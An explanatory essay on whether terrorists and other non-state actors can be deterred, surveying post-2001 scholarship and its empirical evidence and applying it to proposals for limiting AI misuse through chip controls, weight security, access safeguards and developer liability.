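# Whether non-state actors can be deterred, and what that means for AI misuse

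## What deterrence requires, and why it was dismissed after September 2001

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making the action look worse to them than holding back. The idea is ancient, but most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened to devastate the other in reply to an attack. Both were states, with cities to lose and leaders who wanted to survive. A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a government's authority, such as a terrorist group, a criminal gang or a lone attacker. It may have no territory.

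On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Many officials and scholars concluded that deterrence had little or no role against such attackers, but later research found this conclusion too strong. The dispute now also bears on the governance of artificial intelligence. Some proposals assume that threats can restrain rival states but not rogue users, meaning non-state actors who use an AI system to cause serious harm. On this view, governments and developers must keep dangerous capabilities from such users. The strength of this argument depends on which parts of deterrence still work against people who are hard to find and willing to die.

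### A threat joined to an offer

Thomas Schelling, the economist whose books of the 1960s shaped the field, described deterrence as persuading a potential enemy that his own interest lies in avoiding certain actions. The enemy must therefore expect to be better off holding back than acting. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, winter 2005/06) defines a deterrence strategy as one that raises the costs an adversary expects from an action and offers, explicitly or implicitly, a better state of affairs if the adversary refrains. To distinguish deterrence from ordinary persuasion, the definition requires that the deterring side impose at least some of the costs.

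The offer is easy to forget, and a Cold War case in their article shows the result. Extra nuclear weapons can strengthen a state's threat, but they may also give it more reason to strike first. Its promise to leave a well-behaved rival alone then becomes harder to believe, and the rival may decide to strike first itself.

Deterrence resembles a bargain in that it requires some outcome that both sides prefer to a fight in which each does its worst. Enemies who hate each other can still share that preference. But if every loss to one side is a gain to the other, no such outcome exists and deterrence is impossible.

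### Punishment, denial and defence

The political scientist Glenn Snyder, in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), distinguished two ways to change an adversary's mind. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm something the adversary values if it acts. Deterrence by denial makes the action look unlikely to succeed or not worth the effort, so it mainly changes what the adversary expects to achieve. Fortified embassies and reinforced cockpit doors are examples of denial. Trager and Zagorcheva also count a convincing refusal to make concessions, since an attack that succeeds physically may still win the attackers nothing.

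Snyder distinguished defence from both kinds of deterrence, punishment and denial. Defence reduces the damage if deterrence fails, whether or not the attacker takes it into account. For example, a hospital's stock of antidotes is defence if nobody planning a poisoning knows or cares about it. The same stock becomes denial when a would-be poisoner gives up because the antidotes would save the victims.

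In practice, it is hard to tell whether security measures deter attackers or only move them to another method. Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, raises this question about airport security. After 2001 it became nearly impossible to carry box cutters onto an aircraft, and after Richard Reid tried to blow up an airliner in December 2001 it became harder to smuggle a bomb past a checkpoint. The plotters of 2006 turned to liquid explosives hidden in baby bottles and other containers.

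### What has to hold

Deterrence by punishment and by denial both require the adversary to understand the threat and to give enough weight to what it expects to gain and lose. These conditions are modest, since an angry, devout and badly informed group can still drop a plan that looks hopeless.

Deterrence by punishment also requires that the deterring side be able to harm something the adversary values more than whatever it expects to gain by acting. The threat must be credible, so the deterring side needs both the means to carry it out and a reason to do so when the time comes. A state that would be worse off in the long run if it retaliated will have trouble convincing anyone that it would. The promise not to punish an adversary that holds back must be credible too. Wilner also notes that holding back may itself be painful, for instance to a leader whose followers expect action, and that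 the threatened punishment must then outweigh that pain as well.

Even when all this holds, success is hard to see. Observers can see when a threat makes someone act, but when the person does nothing, they cannot easily tell whether the threat mattered or the person never meant to act. As the strategist Colin Gray put it in a line that Wilner quotes, history "does not usually record the dirty deeds that were deterred". The evidence available to everyone in the debate, sceptics included, therefore overrepresents failures, which make the news.

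### An illustrative calculation

Trager and Zagorcheva put the attacker's choice into words: a terrorist holds back when the risks of detection and punishment outweigh the benefit of a successful attack multiplied by its probability. With letters, an attacker acts when

p × B > q × C

where p is the chance of success, B the benefit of success to the attacker, q the chance of punishment and C what that punishment would cost the attacker. All four are the attacker's own estimates. The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the parts fit together.

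| Situation | p × B | q × C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.2 × 150 = 30 | Attack |
| Half the chance of success | 0.25 × 100 = 25 | 0.2 × 150 = 30 | No attack |
| Twice the chance of punishment | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.4 × 150 = 60 | No attack |
| Benefit of 1,000 | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | 0.2 × 150 = 30 | Attack |
| Benefit of 1,000, half the chance of success | 0.25 × 1,000 = 250 | 0.2 × 150 = 30 | Attack |
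| Benefit of 1,000, twice the chance of punishment | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | 0.4 × 150 = 60 | Attack |
| Benefit of 1,000, both changes | 0.25 × 1,000 = 250 | 0.4 × 150 = 60 | Attack |

Either denial or punishment is enough to deter the attacker who puts the benefit at 100, but even the two together do not deter the one who puts it at 1,000. Raising the chance of punishment further would not help, because even certain punishment would mean a loss of 150 for this attacker, against an expected gain of 500. Denial could still succeed in principle, but with the original threat of punishment in place, it would have to reduce the attacker's chance of success to below 3 in 100.

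A defensive measure can save lives even when it fails to deter an attack. Suppose a successful attack would kill 100 people, and the measure cuts the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25. The expected death toll falls from 50 to 25, whatever the attacker thinks about it. A bare threat of punishment that fails to deter saves nobody in the attack it was meant to prevent.

The expected toll stays lower only if the attacker tries once and at the same target. Two attempts at 0.25 bring it back to 50, and a move to a softer target, as Wilner's airport example suggests, could do the same. The calculation also leaves out attitudes to risk. Two equally rational people can choose differently when facing the same odds because one of them likes taking risks.

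### The case against deterring terrorists

The Bush administration's *National Security Strategy* of September 2002 argued that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy" because such an enemy practises wanton destruction, seeks martyrdom and finds its best protection in statelessness. It described deterrence as an effective defence against the Soviet Union, which, at least after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, had been a cautious adversary, generally content with the existing order. Against terrorists, the administration adopted a policy of pre-emption, under which the United States would if necessary strike first, even while unsure of the time and place of the coming attack. In a 2006 address at West Point, President Bush told cadets that terrorists "cannot be deterred – but they will be defeated".

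The word "traditional" limits this claim. One page earlier, the same strategy recommends preparing to limit the effects of chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, partly because this would help deter enemies by persuading them that they could not get what they wanted, which is denial in Snyder's sense. The administration had mostly lost faith in the threat of retaliation.

In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Davis and Jenkins (2002) called the concept of deterrence "both too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism, but they were arguing for a broader strategy that included it. The Pentagon's research agency had asked what al-Qaeda's members hold dear and how the United States might put it at risk. Davis and Jenkins found the question too narrow and proposed a strategy of "influence", which ranged from co-opting some people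 to crushing others. Trager and Zagorcheva nonetheless cite the much-quoted line as a rejection of deterrence, and Fisher (2007) uses it in much the same way in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*.

Trager and Zagorcheva sort the sceptics' arguments into three objections, and each of them attacks a different piece of the calculation.

One objection is that terrorists are irrational. If so, they do not decide by weighing costs and benefits, and changing any of the four numbers would have no effect. Deterrence by denial would then fail as completely as deterrence by punishment. This objection also has the least scholarly support. Trager and Zagorcheva found it mostly in the popular press, and National Review (2003) described the belief that religious zealots cannot be deterred as the conventional wisdom of the time, before disputing it. Some academics came close to making the objection.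 The political scientist Barry Cooper, whom Wilner quotes, wrote that modern terrorists live in a "second reality" of their own construction. But Davis and Jenkins reject the objection in the RAND study, saying outright that "terrorists are not irrational". Robert Pape also contradicts it in *Dying to Win* (2005), where he argued that suicide attacks serve a strategic purpose, which is to force democracies to withdraw troops from land the attackers regard as their own.

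Pape made the second objection, that terrorists value their cause above their lives. After September 2001, Pape wrote, Americans had to expect attackers who might be ready to die, and whom no "fear of punishment or of anything else" would therefore stop. In the example, this is the attacker with a benefit of 1,000, who reasons well and still attacks. Someone who welcomes death may also see little harm in a lethal punishment, or may even count it as a reward, in which case a more certain threat makes the attack more attractive. Terrorists can welcome retaliation for strategic reasons too. Fisher observes that they often try to provoke it, because the civilian casualties bring them support. But Pape's "or of anything else" goes too far, because an attacker who is indifferent to punishment can still care about failure. In the example, a low enough chance of success stops even the attacker who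 wants success most.

The third objection, the return address problem, is that a state has difficulty threatening an attacker it cannot identify or find. The phrase comes from the political scientist Richard Betts, who wrote in 2002 that terrorists "lack a return address" for retaliation and judged deterrence to have "limited efficacy" in modern counterterrorism. The problem lowers the chance of punishment, which undermines the condition that the deterring side can harm something the adversary values. If that chance falls from 0.2 to 0.02 in the example, the expected punishment drops from 30 to 3. Halving the chance of success had been enough to deter the attacker, because it left an expected gain of 25 against an expected punishment of 30. The attacker now goes ahead, and denial would have to cut the expected gain below 3 to prevent that.

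All three objections are about the attacker. Davis and Jenkins saw another difficulty in American policy. Deterrence depends on restraint being met with restraint, yet the United States was trying to eradicate terrorist organisations, and the organisations knew it. Wilner asks whether al-Qaeda's leaders could have believed that the hunt for them would stop if they gave up their campaign. If they could not, the threat of punishment gave them no reason to hold back. An attacker who faces an expected loss of 30 whether or not it attacks will still attack for a gain of 25. Even a fully credible threat can therefore fail if it comes without an offer to spare those who hold back. Fisher adds that the political goals of terrorist groups are often broad, idealistic or unclear, which makes it harder still to say what a state could offer them.

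## How scholars argued that terrorists can be deterred, 2002 to 2024

Before a major attack, other people have usually supplied the attacker with money, training, documents and somewhere to hide. Most of the sceptics' objections concern the attacker in the last minutes before the attack. In 2002, Davis and Jenkins described al-Qaeda as a system of leaders, lieutenants, foot soldiers, recruiters and financiers, supported by friendly heads of state, sympathetic communities and preachers. Threats probably could not have deterred bin Laden, but a rich donor living comfortably at home had wealth, family and prestige to lose. Wilner makes a similar point about the organisation as a whole. Its leaders have to recruit, train, arm and fund their followers, so a state can penalise them at several points.

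Davis and Jenkins thought that asking whether al-Qaeda could be deterred was too coarse. They preferred to ask whom a given measure might influence, to do or not do what, and under what circumstances. On this approach, even the foot soldiers are partly deterrable. Davis and Jenkins read the record of past attacks as evidence that hardened terrorists dislike operational risk. Someone may be ready to die in a spectacular success but much less ready to die in an attack that the police foil.

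In what scholars call indirect deterrence, a state puts pressure on a third party whose help or restraint affects the attacker. This eases the return address problem, since a sponsoring government has territory and a financier has a bank account. Investigators cannot watch every donor in advance, but Trager and Zagorcheva point out that after a large attack they can concentrate on tracing the money behind it. Pursuing those responsible takes political will. After Palestinian militants hijacked the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in 1985, Italy released the leader of the group responsible because the United States would not accept the diplomatic consequences of pressing Italy to hold him. A government may think such consequences too serious to accept just to punish one man, but it has a reason to accept them if it also wants to frighten future organisers.

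Davis and Jenkins wanted to go much further on weapons of mass destruction. They proposed that the United States threaten any state or organisation that even tolerated terrorists acquiring such weapons within its borders, lower the US standard of evidence for guilt, and be ready to remove governments by force. Trager and Zagorcheva also expected threats against sponsors to work best for the largest attacks, because a powerful state will probably respond more forcefully to a larger attack. A capable sponsor might still get away with supporting small attacks, and some groups have no state sponsor to threaten.

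### Sorting groups by what they want

Davis and Jenkins separated terrorists who live for the struggle itself from those with practical political goals, who may give up violence once they no longer need it. Trager and Zagorcheva drew finer distinctions using two factors. The first is how strongly a group is motivated, meaning how much it values its political goals over things such as life, liberty, property and social standing. The second is whether the deterring state, or another government it can influence, could accommodate some of those goals.

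| | Some aims can be accommodated | No aims can be accommodated |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker motivation** | Threaten life, liberty or property | Threaten life, liberty or property |
| **Stronger motivation** | Threaten the political aims, and offer to leave them alone | No lasting deterrence, at best a delay |

Threats against life, liberty and property work best early in a plot. Trager and Zagorcheva trace the September 2001 attacks to 1996, when they say Mohammed Atta began planning and recruiting in Hamburg. Over the following years the plotters had to arrange money, visas, lodging and flying lessons, and at any stage someone might have caught them or they might have given up.

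Threats work better early in a plot, when the attacker is less likely to succeed. In the invented example used earlier, the attacker values success at 100. At the start of a plot, the chance of success might be 0.1, so the expected gain is only 10. A 0.1 chance of a punishment with a harm of 150 gives an expected loss of 15, which is enough to deter the attacker. By the day of the attack, the chance of success may have risen to 0.5 and the expected gain to 50, so the same threat no longer works. However, Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that the early stages are often the hardest to detect.

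Strongly motivated groups will risk prison and death, so the state has to threaten something they care about more, their cause. Most groups on the US terrorist list were chiefly interested in a local conflict in which the United States had little stake. Washington could therefore offer to stay out of the conflict if the group refused to help al-Qaeda, and threaten to tip the balance against the group if it did help. A state can carry out much of this threat without finding the group's members, for example by sending aid to the government the group is fighting or restricting the group's fundraising abroad. Strong motivation even helps deterrence here, because people who care intensely about a cause do not like to put it at risk.

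Trager and Zagorcheva's example of a limited bargain with a determined group later broke down. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon to try to break Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Some 400,000 people fled north, and Hezbollah kept firing rockets into Israel. An American-brokered agreement then committed Hezbollah not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its Lebanese ally not to attack Lebanese civilians. In 2005 Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally contained the conflict since. In July 2006 Israel and Hezbollah went to war, and Hezbollah fired thousands of rockets into northern Israel. About ten years of partial restraint is still a substantial result, but it depended on both sides continuing to prefer the bargain.

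A state facing many groups may also be unable to deter them by threatening them all, because they may realise that it lacks the resources to punish them all at once. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest threatening to concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous. Each group then has a reason to be a little less violent than the others, and since none can be sure what the others will do, all of them should hold back. This assumes that the groups watch one another closely and that the state can tell which is most dangerous.

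Some highly motivated groups have no goals that the state could accept. Trager and Zagorcheva place only parts of the al-Qaeda network in this category for the United States. Such a group values its cause more than anything the state could threaten, and the state has no bargain to offer, so deterrence as Trager and Zagorcheva define it is impossible. The group may still pause its attacks if it fears that retaliation would interrupt preparations for something bigger. This "temporary deterrence" gives the state time to attack the group first, but it can also make the state complacent, and the violence that follows is likely to be worse.

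### Two groups in the southern Philippines

Trager and Zagorcheva tested the argument on the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for greater autonomy for Muslims in the southern Philippines. The group was clearly highly motivated, since it kept fighting after an all-out government offensive overran its main base in 2000. It had also helped more dangerous organisations. According to intelligence sources, it had opened that base to foreign jihadists at bin Laden's request, and members of Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian network linked to al-Qaeda, had trained people there.

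After September 2001 the United States and the Philippines threatened to put the MILF on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations, which would have restricted its fundraising abroad. The American ambassador warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its links to Jemaah Islamiah. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah operatives. It later gave intelligence and operational support to the Philippine military against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller Islamist group that lived largely on ransoms, and against a kidnapping gang that had broken away from the MILF.

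The two governments had used force against Abu Sayyaf. From January to July 2002, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers tried to neutralise the group and free three hostages. They killed several hundred members, but most of the leaders survived and could still plan attacks. One hostage survived and two died. The group moved from the island of Basilan to Jolo and carried out more bombings, one of which killed an American soldier.

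The MILF case is a useful test because the group had already worked with al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah, so it evidently saw some benefit in doing so. A group that never meant to act can look deterred. The pressure also rose sharply after September 2001, for reasons that had little to do with the MILF.

Still, this is only one case, and its timing raises doubts. The press reports that Trager and Zagorcheva cite for the ambassador's warnings date from 2003, after the promise to help with arrests, so the threat over the $30 million cannot explain that promise unless officials had made it privately beforehand. They also cite an October 2003 news report as a source for the earlier links, but according to its headline, Jemaah Islamiah was still working with the MILF. Peace talks had also begun before September 2001, and Trager and Zagorcheva admit they can only speculate about how much the threats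 contributed to later progress in the talks.

The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate deterrence from force. Abu Sayyaf had a few hundred members and was mainly after money, whereas the MILF was much larger and wanted political concessions that the Philippine government seemed willing to discuss. The campaign against Abu Sayyaf may also have frightened the MILF. Trager and Zagorcheva say it must have been at least an implicit threat. If so, using force against Abu Sayyaf helped make the threat to the MILF believable, even though it did poorly against Abu Sayyaf itself.

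### Denial and the move to softer targets

Trager and Zagorcheva think denial can work against all four kinds of group, including those that no threat will influence. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that some groups cannot be deterred at all, unless one distinguishes giving up a campaign from giving up a particular attack. Al-Qaeda's core would not abandon its war because an embassy had thicker walls, but it might decide not to attack that embassy.

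A terrorist group deterred from bombing one building might bomb another. In August 1998 al-Qaeda attacked the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed more than 200 people, partly because American buildings in Africa were less well guarded than those in the Middle East. Critics took this as proof that fortification was futile, but Trager and Zagorcheva draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the attackers had to settle for less valuable targets, and that terrorism would have been more attractive if the valuable ones had been open to them. The targets may have been less valuable politically, but people in Nairobi were still killed. Whether denying attackers a target reduces total harm depends on how many people their second choice endangers and whether they attack it at all.

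In a footnote, Davis and Jenkins distinguish two kinds of imperfect defence. One has "open doors", and it may deter nobody, because an attacker who knows of an open door can simply use it. The other catches people at random and misses many of them. If a checkpoint unpredictably stops one person in three, every attacker faces a real chance of failure. Since terrorists dislike operational risk, the checkpoint may deter many of them.

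### Attacking the justification

Deterrence by delegitimization weakens the religious, moral or political arguments that a group and its supporters use to justify violence. Davis and Jenkins described an early form of the idea in 2002, when they broke a would-be martyr's decision into four beliefs: that the act is righteous, that the future is intolerable without action, that heaven will reward it, and that loved ones will benefit or at least not suffer unreasonably. They suggested that respected clerics and Muslim leaders might undermine some of these beliefs. Stopping the payments that families of Palestinian suicide attackers were receiving could also weaken the belief about loved ones.

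Alex Wilner's *Deterring the Undeterrable* (2011) treated delegitimization, along with punishment and denial, as a way to deter terrorists. In *Delegitimizing al-Qaida* (2014), Jerry Mark Long and Wilner argued that the United States and its allies could challenge the story that won al-Qaeda recruits and supporters. By 2024 the idea was standard. NSI (2024), an American research firm, says a state can put at risk a violent non-state actor's popularity, prestige and social, political and religious legitimacy, as well as its leadership, cohesion and safe havens.

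One case shows how delegitimization might work. Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, better known as Dr Fadl, wrote books that al-Qaeda used to justify its violence. In 2007, from an Egyptian prison, he published a work that condemned much of that violence on religious grounds. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, published a book in reply the next year.

Zawahiri wrote a whole book against Dr Fadl, which suggests that Dr Fadl's criticism mattered. But nobody can point to a plot that someone dropped after reading him, and al-Qaeda's sympathisers could answer that he was a prisoner writing what his jailers wanted. A government that promotes such a critic too openly makes this answer more convincing. It is also doubtful that the episode counts as deterrence on Trager and Zagorcheva's definition, which requires the deterring side to impose some of the cost.

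### Agreement without much evidence

In *Terrorism and the Fourth Wave in Deterrence Research*, Knopf (2010) reviewed the scholarship since September 2001 and found a surprising consensus that deterrence was still potentially relevant to terrorism but would not be fully effective. Scholars had focused most on indirect deterrence, denial and delegitimization.

Scholars disagreed most about whether a state should threaten to retaliate against the societies that terrorists claim to represent. A state can make such a threat without knowing where the terrorists are, and the threat might turn a community against them. But carrying it out would mean punishing people for what others did. Trager and Zagorcheva declined to pursue the option because it could also bring the group new recruits.

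Davis and Jenkins had made a related argument about biological weapons. They argued that deterrence would be much stronger if people in the Middle East believed that smallpox released in the United States would inevitably spread back to them and kill huge numbers, though they called the idea controversial. This differs from a threat to retaliate because the disease would do the harm without any American decision. For the same reason, it is closer to persuasion than to deterrence as Trager and Zagorcheva define it.

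Knopf also called for more empirical research. A year with few attacks is hard to credit to deterrence, because attackers may have been in prison, saving their strength or busy in another country, rather than afraid. There is also little research on whether interventions displace violence. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, an evidence map from 2023, covers 70 studies, 58 of them about policing. Only 14 measured terrorist incidents, and only one measured whether an intervention moved the violence elsewhere or spread its benefits.

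Wilner tried to measure deterrence in a 2010 article on targeted killings in Afghanistan, comparing Taliban activity before and after the deaths of senior commanders. He reported that the group's operations became less professional and less successful afterwards. This is good evidence that the killings hurt the Taliban but weaker evidence of deterrence, since attacks tend to go wrong when an experienced commander dies, even if the successor is not afraid.

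The most ambitious test, a 2023 study by Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues, seemed to give clearer results. It used annual reports from Europol, the EU's police agency, to compare the rate of terrorist attacks in each of 28 EU member states from 2006 to 2021 with that country's arrests, charges, convictions and average prison sentences the year before. A 1 per cent rise in the arrest rate was associated with a 0.017 per cent fall in the terrorism rate, and a 1 per cent rise in the conviction rate with a fall of about 0.09 per cent. More charges were associated with slightly more terrorism, and longer sentences did not deter it. The effects were small, but the pattern matched a familiar idea about ordinary crime, that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity.

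The numbers are unreliable. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values*, tried to reproduce them from the data that Wolfowicz and colleagues had posted, and got estimates at least 77.7 per cent smaller. The data also had serious faults. No attack took place in 305 of the 420 country-years analysed, so the attack-rate variable should have been zero in all of them, but it took 292 different positive values. Wolfowicz and colleagues seem to have treated the arrest rate as a probability, but it was the number of arrests divided by the number of attacks. It was 16,600 per cent for Belgium in 2018, and undefined wherever there were no attacks.

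Many other figures were missing, and the dataset recorded them as zeros. If a country had sentenced no terrorists in a given year, its average sentence was entered as zero, the same value as if convicted terrorists there had received no prison time. Fitzgerald calculated that at most 180 of the 420 observations had the data the analysis needed. After the filled-in values were removed and other reasonable corrections made, none of the four measures had a statistically significant effect. Arrests may still deter terrorists, because an analysis with so few usable observations could easily miss a modest effect.

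A study of a single country avoids some of these problems because it can use monthly figures from one legal system. *Does Incapacitation Effectively Deter the Occurrence of Terror Attacks?* uses 177 months of Israeli data from 2009 to 2023 and reports that incarceration consistently deterred terrorism. But people in prison cannot easily carry out attacks, and monthly totals make it hard to separate that effect from fear among those still at large. It is also unclear how far results from Israel apply elsewhere. In *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?*, Wolfowicz and Salama note that countries counter violent extremism in considerably different ways, though Western countries at least have the criminal justice system in common.

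## Why proposals for AI turned to limiting capability, 2023 to early 2025

Societies deal with most deliberate harm by catching and punishing people afterwards. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) thought AI misuse would often call for the same approach. But they argued that punishment would sometimes come too late, and tried to work out when developers and governments should step in earlier and limit what people can do with AI.

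They describe misuse as a chain of steps in which someone acquires the capabilities to do harm, uses them and hurts people, and then others respond. At the start of the chain, developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, filter requests and answers, or turn away known scammers and suspected terrorists. Governments can restrict the sale of the specialised chips that large models run on. They can also restrict things other than AI, since a toxin's design causes harm only if someone makes the toxin and spreads it. Later in the chain, a social media company can label or remove fake images, and courts can punish whoever made them.

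The best place to intervene depends on the misuse. Spear phishing, for example, uses messages tailored to trick a particular person. A model that refused to write such messages would also refuse a lot of honest marketing, so Anderljung and Hazell mainly favor email systems that flag suspicious messages.

Anderljung and Hazell reach a different answer for toxins. In 2021 two researchers changed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises toxicity, to reward it instead. Within hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Because an attacker could release a poison almost anywhere, and police would ideally stop the plot before that, Anderljung and Hazell favour offering such programs only through an online service that withholds the most toxic designs from unapproved users and records who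 asked for what. They add that controls on chemicals, and on the companies that make them to order, probably matter even more.

This scheme still includes punishment. The service's records would help police find the culprit, and Anderljung and Hazell expect that tracing harmful text to the user who generated it would discourage others from trying.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

Almost any measure against misuse also hinders legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as two ratios multiplied together. The value ratio is the harm from misuse divided by the benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the percentage by which a measure reduces the harm, divided by the percentage by which it reduces the benefit. (One sentence in their paper inverts this ratio, but their equation is correct.) The product is the harm prevented per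 unit of benefit lost. If it is above 1, the measure does more good than damage, not counting the cost of running it.

As an invented example, suppose a model brings benefits worth 100 and its misuse does harm worth 20, so the value ratio is 0.2. A filter that halves the harm and removes 5 per cent of the benefit has a targetedness ratio of 10. The product of the two ratios is 2, because the filter prevents harm worth 10 and removes benefits worth 5. A cruder filter that halves both the harm and the benefit has a product of 0.2, because it prevents the same harm but removes benefits worth 50.

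Real figures are hard to find, and Anderljung and Hazell leave estimating them to future research. They say that restricting a capability is more likely to be justified when measures later in the chain don't work well enough, when the potential harm is large, and when the restriction barely affects legitimate use. Nuclear weapons show how later measures can fall short. Missile defence is difficult, and threats of retaliation could escalate a conflict, so states would rather not depend on them and try to stop the weapons from spreading. This argument requires only that deterrence might fail and that the failure would be terrible, even if no actor is undeterrable.

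Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that relying on restrictions alone becomes less feasible as AI gets cheaper to develop, and that society also has to adapt to the capabilities that spread.

### Deterring states and restricting rogue users

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) drew a sharper line between states and everyone else. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. In March 2025 they proposed that states deter one another through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that tried to use AI to dominate the others would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project by hacking it, recruiting insiders or, if all else failed, bombing the data centres, and this expectation should deter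 it from trying.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe deterrence as constraining what states intend to do. They add that "because rogue actors are less predictable", governments must also limit what these actors can do. They call this part of the strategy nonproliferation, by analogy with efforts to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. It means keeping dangerous AI capabilities from rogue users by controlling chips, model weights and access to models.

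Hendrycks and colleagues base much of their case on how much damage a rogue user could do with AI. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group guided by AI could do far worse, especially with a contagious disease. They also think attackers have the advantage. A new pathogen can spread faster than scientists can develop a treatment, and power and water systems can go for years without security updates because their operators cannot shut them down. If they are right, AI meets two of Anderljung and Hazell's conditions, since the harm is large and later measures are weak.

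### Chips, weights and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips against the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Officials would also check that chips declared obsolete had gone out of use, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

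The chips themselves could help with enforcement. A chip can calculate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to reach it from several known points, and it could shut down if it were in the wrong country. It could also require regular cryptographic permission to keep running, so a stolen chip would soon become useless. These measures would make it much harder for a rogue user to assemble the computing power for a large model, but they would do little to prevent misuse of a small, specialised one, since the MegaSyn researchers needed only a laptop.

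The plan depends on rival governments cooperating. Hendrycks and colleagues think they would, because no state gains from terrorists having these capabilities. They point out that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials. But in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue were still asking whether their countries could coordinate on the problem.

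Controlling chips is not enough if someone can steal a finished model. Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model, remove its safeguards and train it further. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to give access to the weights only to staff who need it, require more than a password at login, and watch for employees who might leak the weights because of their beliefs. Governments would help with background checks and share what they know about hackers' methods.

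The aim is to stop theft by well-funded terrorist groups, but not by the most capable intelligence agencies. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that keeping those agencies out could take years and would drive away foreign researchers whom American companies need. This aim makes sense only if theft by a foreign government is less dangerous than theft by terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues believe it is, partly because they expect governments to deter one another.

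A developer can also release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, but it can't withdraw access afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that open release has benefits and want developers to weigh them case by case. But they propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the abilities of an expert virologist.

For models that companies offer to the public, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on access controls, the rules and technical measures that determine who may use a model and for what. Developers train the model to refuse requests that would help terrorists. Separate filters check users' requests and the model's answers, and "circuit breakers" inside the model interrupt it when its processing turns to weapons. A virologist who proved a legitimate need could get fuller access, while a new anonymous account would stay restricted. The company could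 close the account of anyone who kept trying to get around the safeguards, and identity checks would make it harder for that person to return under another name.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect any of these layers to work every time. They report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. An automated attacker could make that many attempts if nobody closed its accounts, so the filters and the identity checks depend on each other.

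### Making developers partly liable

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to a licensing system like the nuclear industry's as a way to keep the safeguards up to date. They argue that the best safeguards change every year and that most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Under their proposal, the law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone maliciously used its AI to cause significant harm, for instance by making a weapon of mass destruction. This would give the developer a reason to improve its safeguards without waiting for government instructions.

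A law of this kind would resemble indirect deterrence, with the developer in the place of a terrorist group's financier or state sponsor. Anderljung and Hazell point to American banking law, which lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50 and so gives banks a reason to invest in preventing fraud.

Banks see fraud every day, however, and can compare the cost of preventing it with the losses. An AI developer would be guarding against a disaster that may never happen and that could cost more than the company is worth. Damage beyond the company's worth adds nothing to what it stands to lose, so liability may give it too little reason to prevent the worst cases. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't say how large the developer's share should be, or what would rebut the presumption.

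### From unpredictable to undeterrable

Like the sceptics in the older debate about terrorism, Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that terrorists can be deterred, but they assume this more than they argue for it. Their 52 references include Herman Kahn on nuclear war and James Fearon on why rational states fight, but no research on deterring terrorists. Anderljung and Hazell don't cite that research either, though they thank Robert Trager, who co-wrote *Deterring Terrorism*, for feedback.

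Trager now co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three ways to govern AI internationally: a nonproliferation regime, a verification regime, and an international monopoly. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible. Jeffrey Knopf, who reviewed the research on deterring terrorism, lists mostly publications about nuclear weapons, deterrence and arms control in his curriculum vitae, and none about AI (Knopf, 2025). Alex Wilner has written about AI, but mainly about how states might use it to deter criminals, terrorists and other states.

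Hendrycks and colleagues repeat two of the old objections. They write that their plan for states requires keeping destabilising AI capabilities in the hands of "rational actors", which suggests that others are irrational. Few scholars of terrorism would accept that about terrorists in general. Hendrycks and colleagues make a stronger point when they warn that AI may make attacks harder to trace, which would make the return address problem worse.

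Unpredictability is a poor reason to give up on deterrence altogether. A shopkeeper can't predict which customers will steal, but a camera puts some of them off. Unpredictability does show that a government can't count on a threat to stop everyone, which matters a great deal if one attacker could start a pandemic.

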